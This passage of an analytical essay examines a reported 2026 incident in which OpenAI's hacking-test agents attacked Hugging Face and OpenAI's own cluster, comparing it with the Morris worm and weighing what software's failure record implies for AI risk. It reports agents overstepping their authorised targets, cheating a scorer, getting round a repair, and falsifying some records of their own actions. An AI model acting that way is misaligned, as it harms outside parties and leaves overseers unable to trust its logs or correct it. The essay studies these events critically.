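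OpenAI's engineers used a kind of repair that works on conventional software. They found specific weaknesses and closed them, and as far as anyone has reported, those weaknesses stayed closed. But they hadn't changed the models' tendency to look for a way round an obstacle, which OpenAI later traced partly to training. One training run had rewarded this sort of cheating, which became more common during the run, and that run contributed to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, and it will have to judge by their behaviour whether this has worked.

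The attack died down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators don't know. Over the following week, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

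Much of this account depends on OpenAI's word. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the days around the attack, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The investigators spent six days on its premises and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

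### The worm and the agents compared

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the incident to the Morris worm, according to ExecutiveGov. In both cases, an experiment got out of hand without anyone intending harm.

| | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the experiment | To measure the size of the network | To measure how well the models could hack |
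| Extent | About 6,000 computers | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face, and part of OpenAI's own network |
| Range of methods | The few that Morris wrote | New ones that agents found, shared and combined |
| When something blocked it | Tried the next method on its list | Looked for a method nobody had given it |
| Time before people understood it | Hours | Weeks |
| How it ended | Outsiders took the program apart and disconnected machines | Many runs ended by themselves, and OpenAI stopped the rest |

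People who stress continuity can point out that the simpler program disrupted far more computers and that OpenAI failed in familiar ways. It relied on a single barrier, and the staff who saw the early signs didn't understand them or didn't pass them on. Protections it already had would have helped. In a later test, its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and controls OpenAI uses for paying customers. OpenAI also says the monitoring it used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends heavily on what institutions do.

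Some would go further and deny that the agents did anything very surprising. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, notes that their test instructions were to attack a server and that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running other people's code. The instructions explain why the agents were hacking but not why they chose Hugging Face, since they had permission to attack only the software in their task. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the task and carried on. A few refused, and one of those called the attack clearly unethical.

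On the other side, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. Morris chose every method his worm used, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses, divided the work among themselves, bargained for each other's help and argued over tactics. Their behavior was far more varied than the worm's, though all of it took place on computers and for one test. This is some evidence of breadth, but not of a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

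The incident also comes closer than the worm to a machine resisting correction. Agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Nobody had programmed this behaviour into the agents, whereas Morris had programmed it into his worm. People use such records to detect problems, so a system that can alter them is harder to correct even if preventing correction is not its goal.

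Nothing in the published accounts shows that the agents had such a wish. They were trying to fool a scorer, and they were probably just dealing with an obstacle when they got round OpenAI's repair. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about a report on losing control of AI, says that control is lost when a model departs so far from its authorised limits that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". The agents did exceed their limits, but OpenAI failed to constrain them mainly because it didn't understand what they were doing, and it was able to stop the tests once it decided to.

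### Surviving the failure

The history of software is encouraging partly because people have had many attempts at getting it right. They repaired Heartbleed and Log4Shell after the damage was done. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* responds to people who think making AI safe may be no harder than inventing the steam engine, and argues that this kind of progress depends on surviving each failure. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, because earlier steam engines had stayed in one place and didn't need them. He allegedly crashed it into a wall. Later inventors could learn from such mistakes only because people survived them. According to the essay, a mistake of that size with a machine much more intelligent than its makers might kill everyone.

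Commenters on the essay replied that AI companies build many smaller versions of a system before the big one, rather than jumping from a water pump to a vehicle, and that the smaller versions should reveal most of the problems. One commenter also objected that a new and catastrophic fault may be possible at every step without being likely at any one step. This is a fair criticism of the essay's claim that people will "likely" die. The essay describes a risk that the next system will behave well in tests and fail only afterwards, but doesn't estimate how probable that is.

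The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Early warnings did come from agents that did little damage, as the commenters would expect. But OpenAI ran the tests again after a repair that fixed only half of the problem. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

People must be able to intervene in a software failure as well as survive it. The subpostmasters had no power to correct Horizon, and Knight Capital's staff could stop their servers but didn't understand the fault. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on OpenAI's own computers. If the agents had copied themselves to machines elsewhere, as the worm did, ending the tests would not have been enough to stop them.

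### What a good record can show

Suppose people have lived through 100 serious software failures and recovered from every one. This is good evidence that such failures are usually survivable, but it does not rule out a small risk each time. If each failure had a 3 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of recovering from all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of nearly 3 per cent per failure. At that rate, the chance of at least one unrecoverable failure in the next 50 would be about 78 per cent. And if an unrecoverable failure would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record would find that people had recovered every time, however large the risk had been.

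The calculation also depends on future failures resembling earlier ones. An insurer with fifty years of claims from cyclists knows very little about what to charge the first motorist. A payroll program can do limited harm because it does only one thing. It can underpay people, but it can't break into the bank to find out how the auditors work. Its good record is due partly to this narrowness, so the record is weak evidence about a system without that limit.

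Some of the record does carry over to broader systems, because it is about the people in charge. The Post Office and Knight both had warnings that they didn't act on, and OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what its agents had been doing. People will probably make the same mistakes with more capable machines. These mistakes are the part of software's history most likely to repeat, and anyone who cites that history as a reason for calm has to account for them.

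Rejecting the precedent argument removes one reason for calm, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Plenty of unprecedented things have turned out well, including the eradication of smallpox, the first human disease to be eradicated. Showing that AI is dangerous requires separate arguments that its goals will differ from what people want, that it can get enough power to do great harm, and that people won't be able to correct it in time. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for the first two, though on a small scale and with safeguards switched off. It is much weaker evidence for the third, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that no spreadsheet has ever done anything similar and still expect ordinary institutions to keep such systems under control, provided that somebody acts on the alerts.
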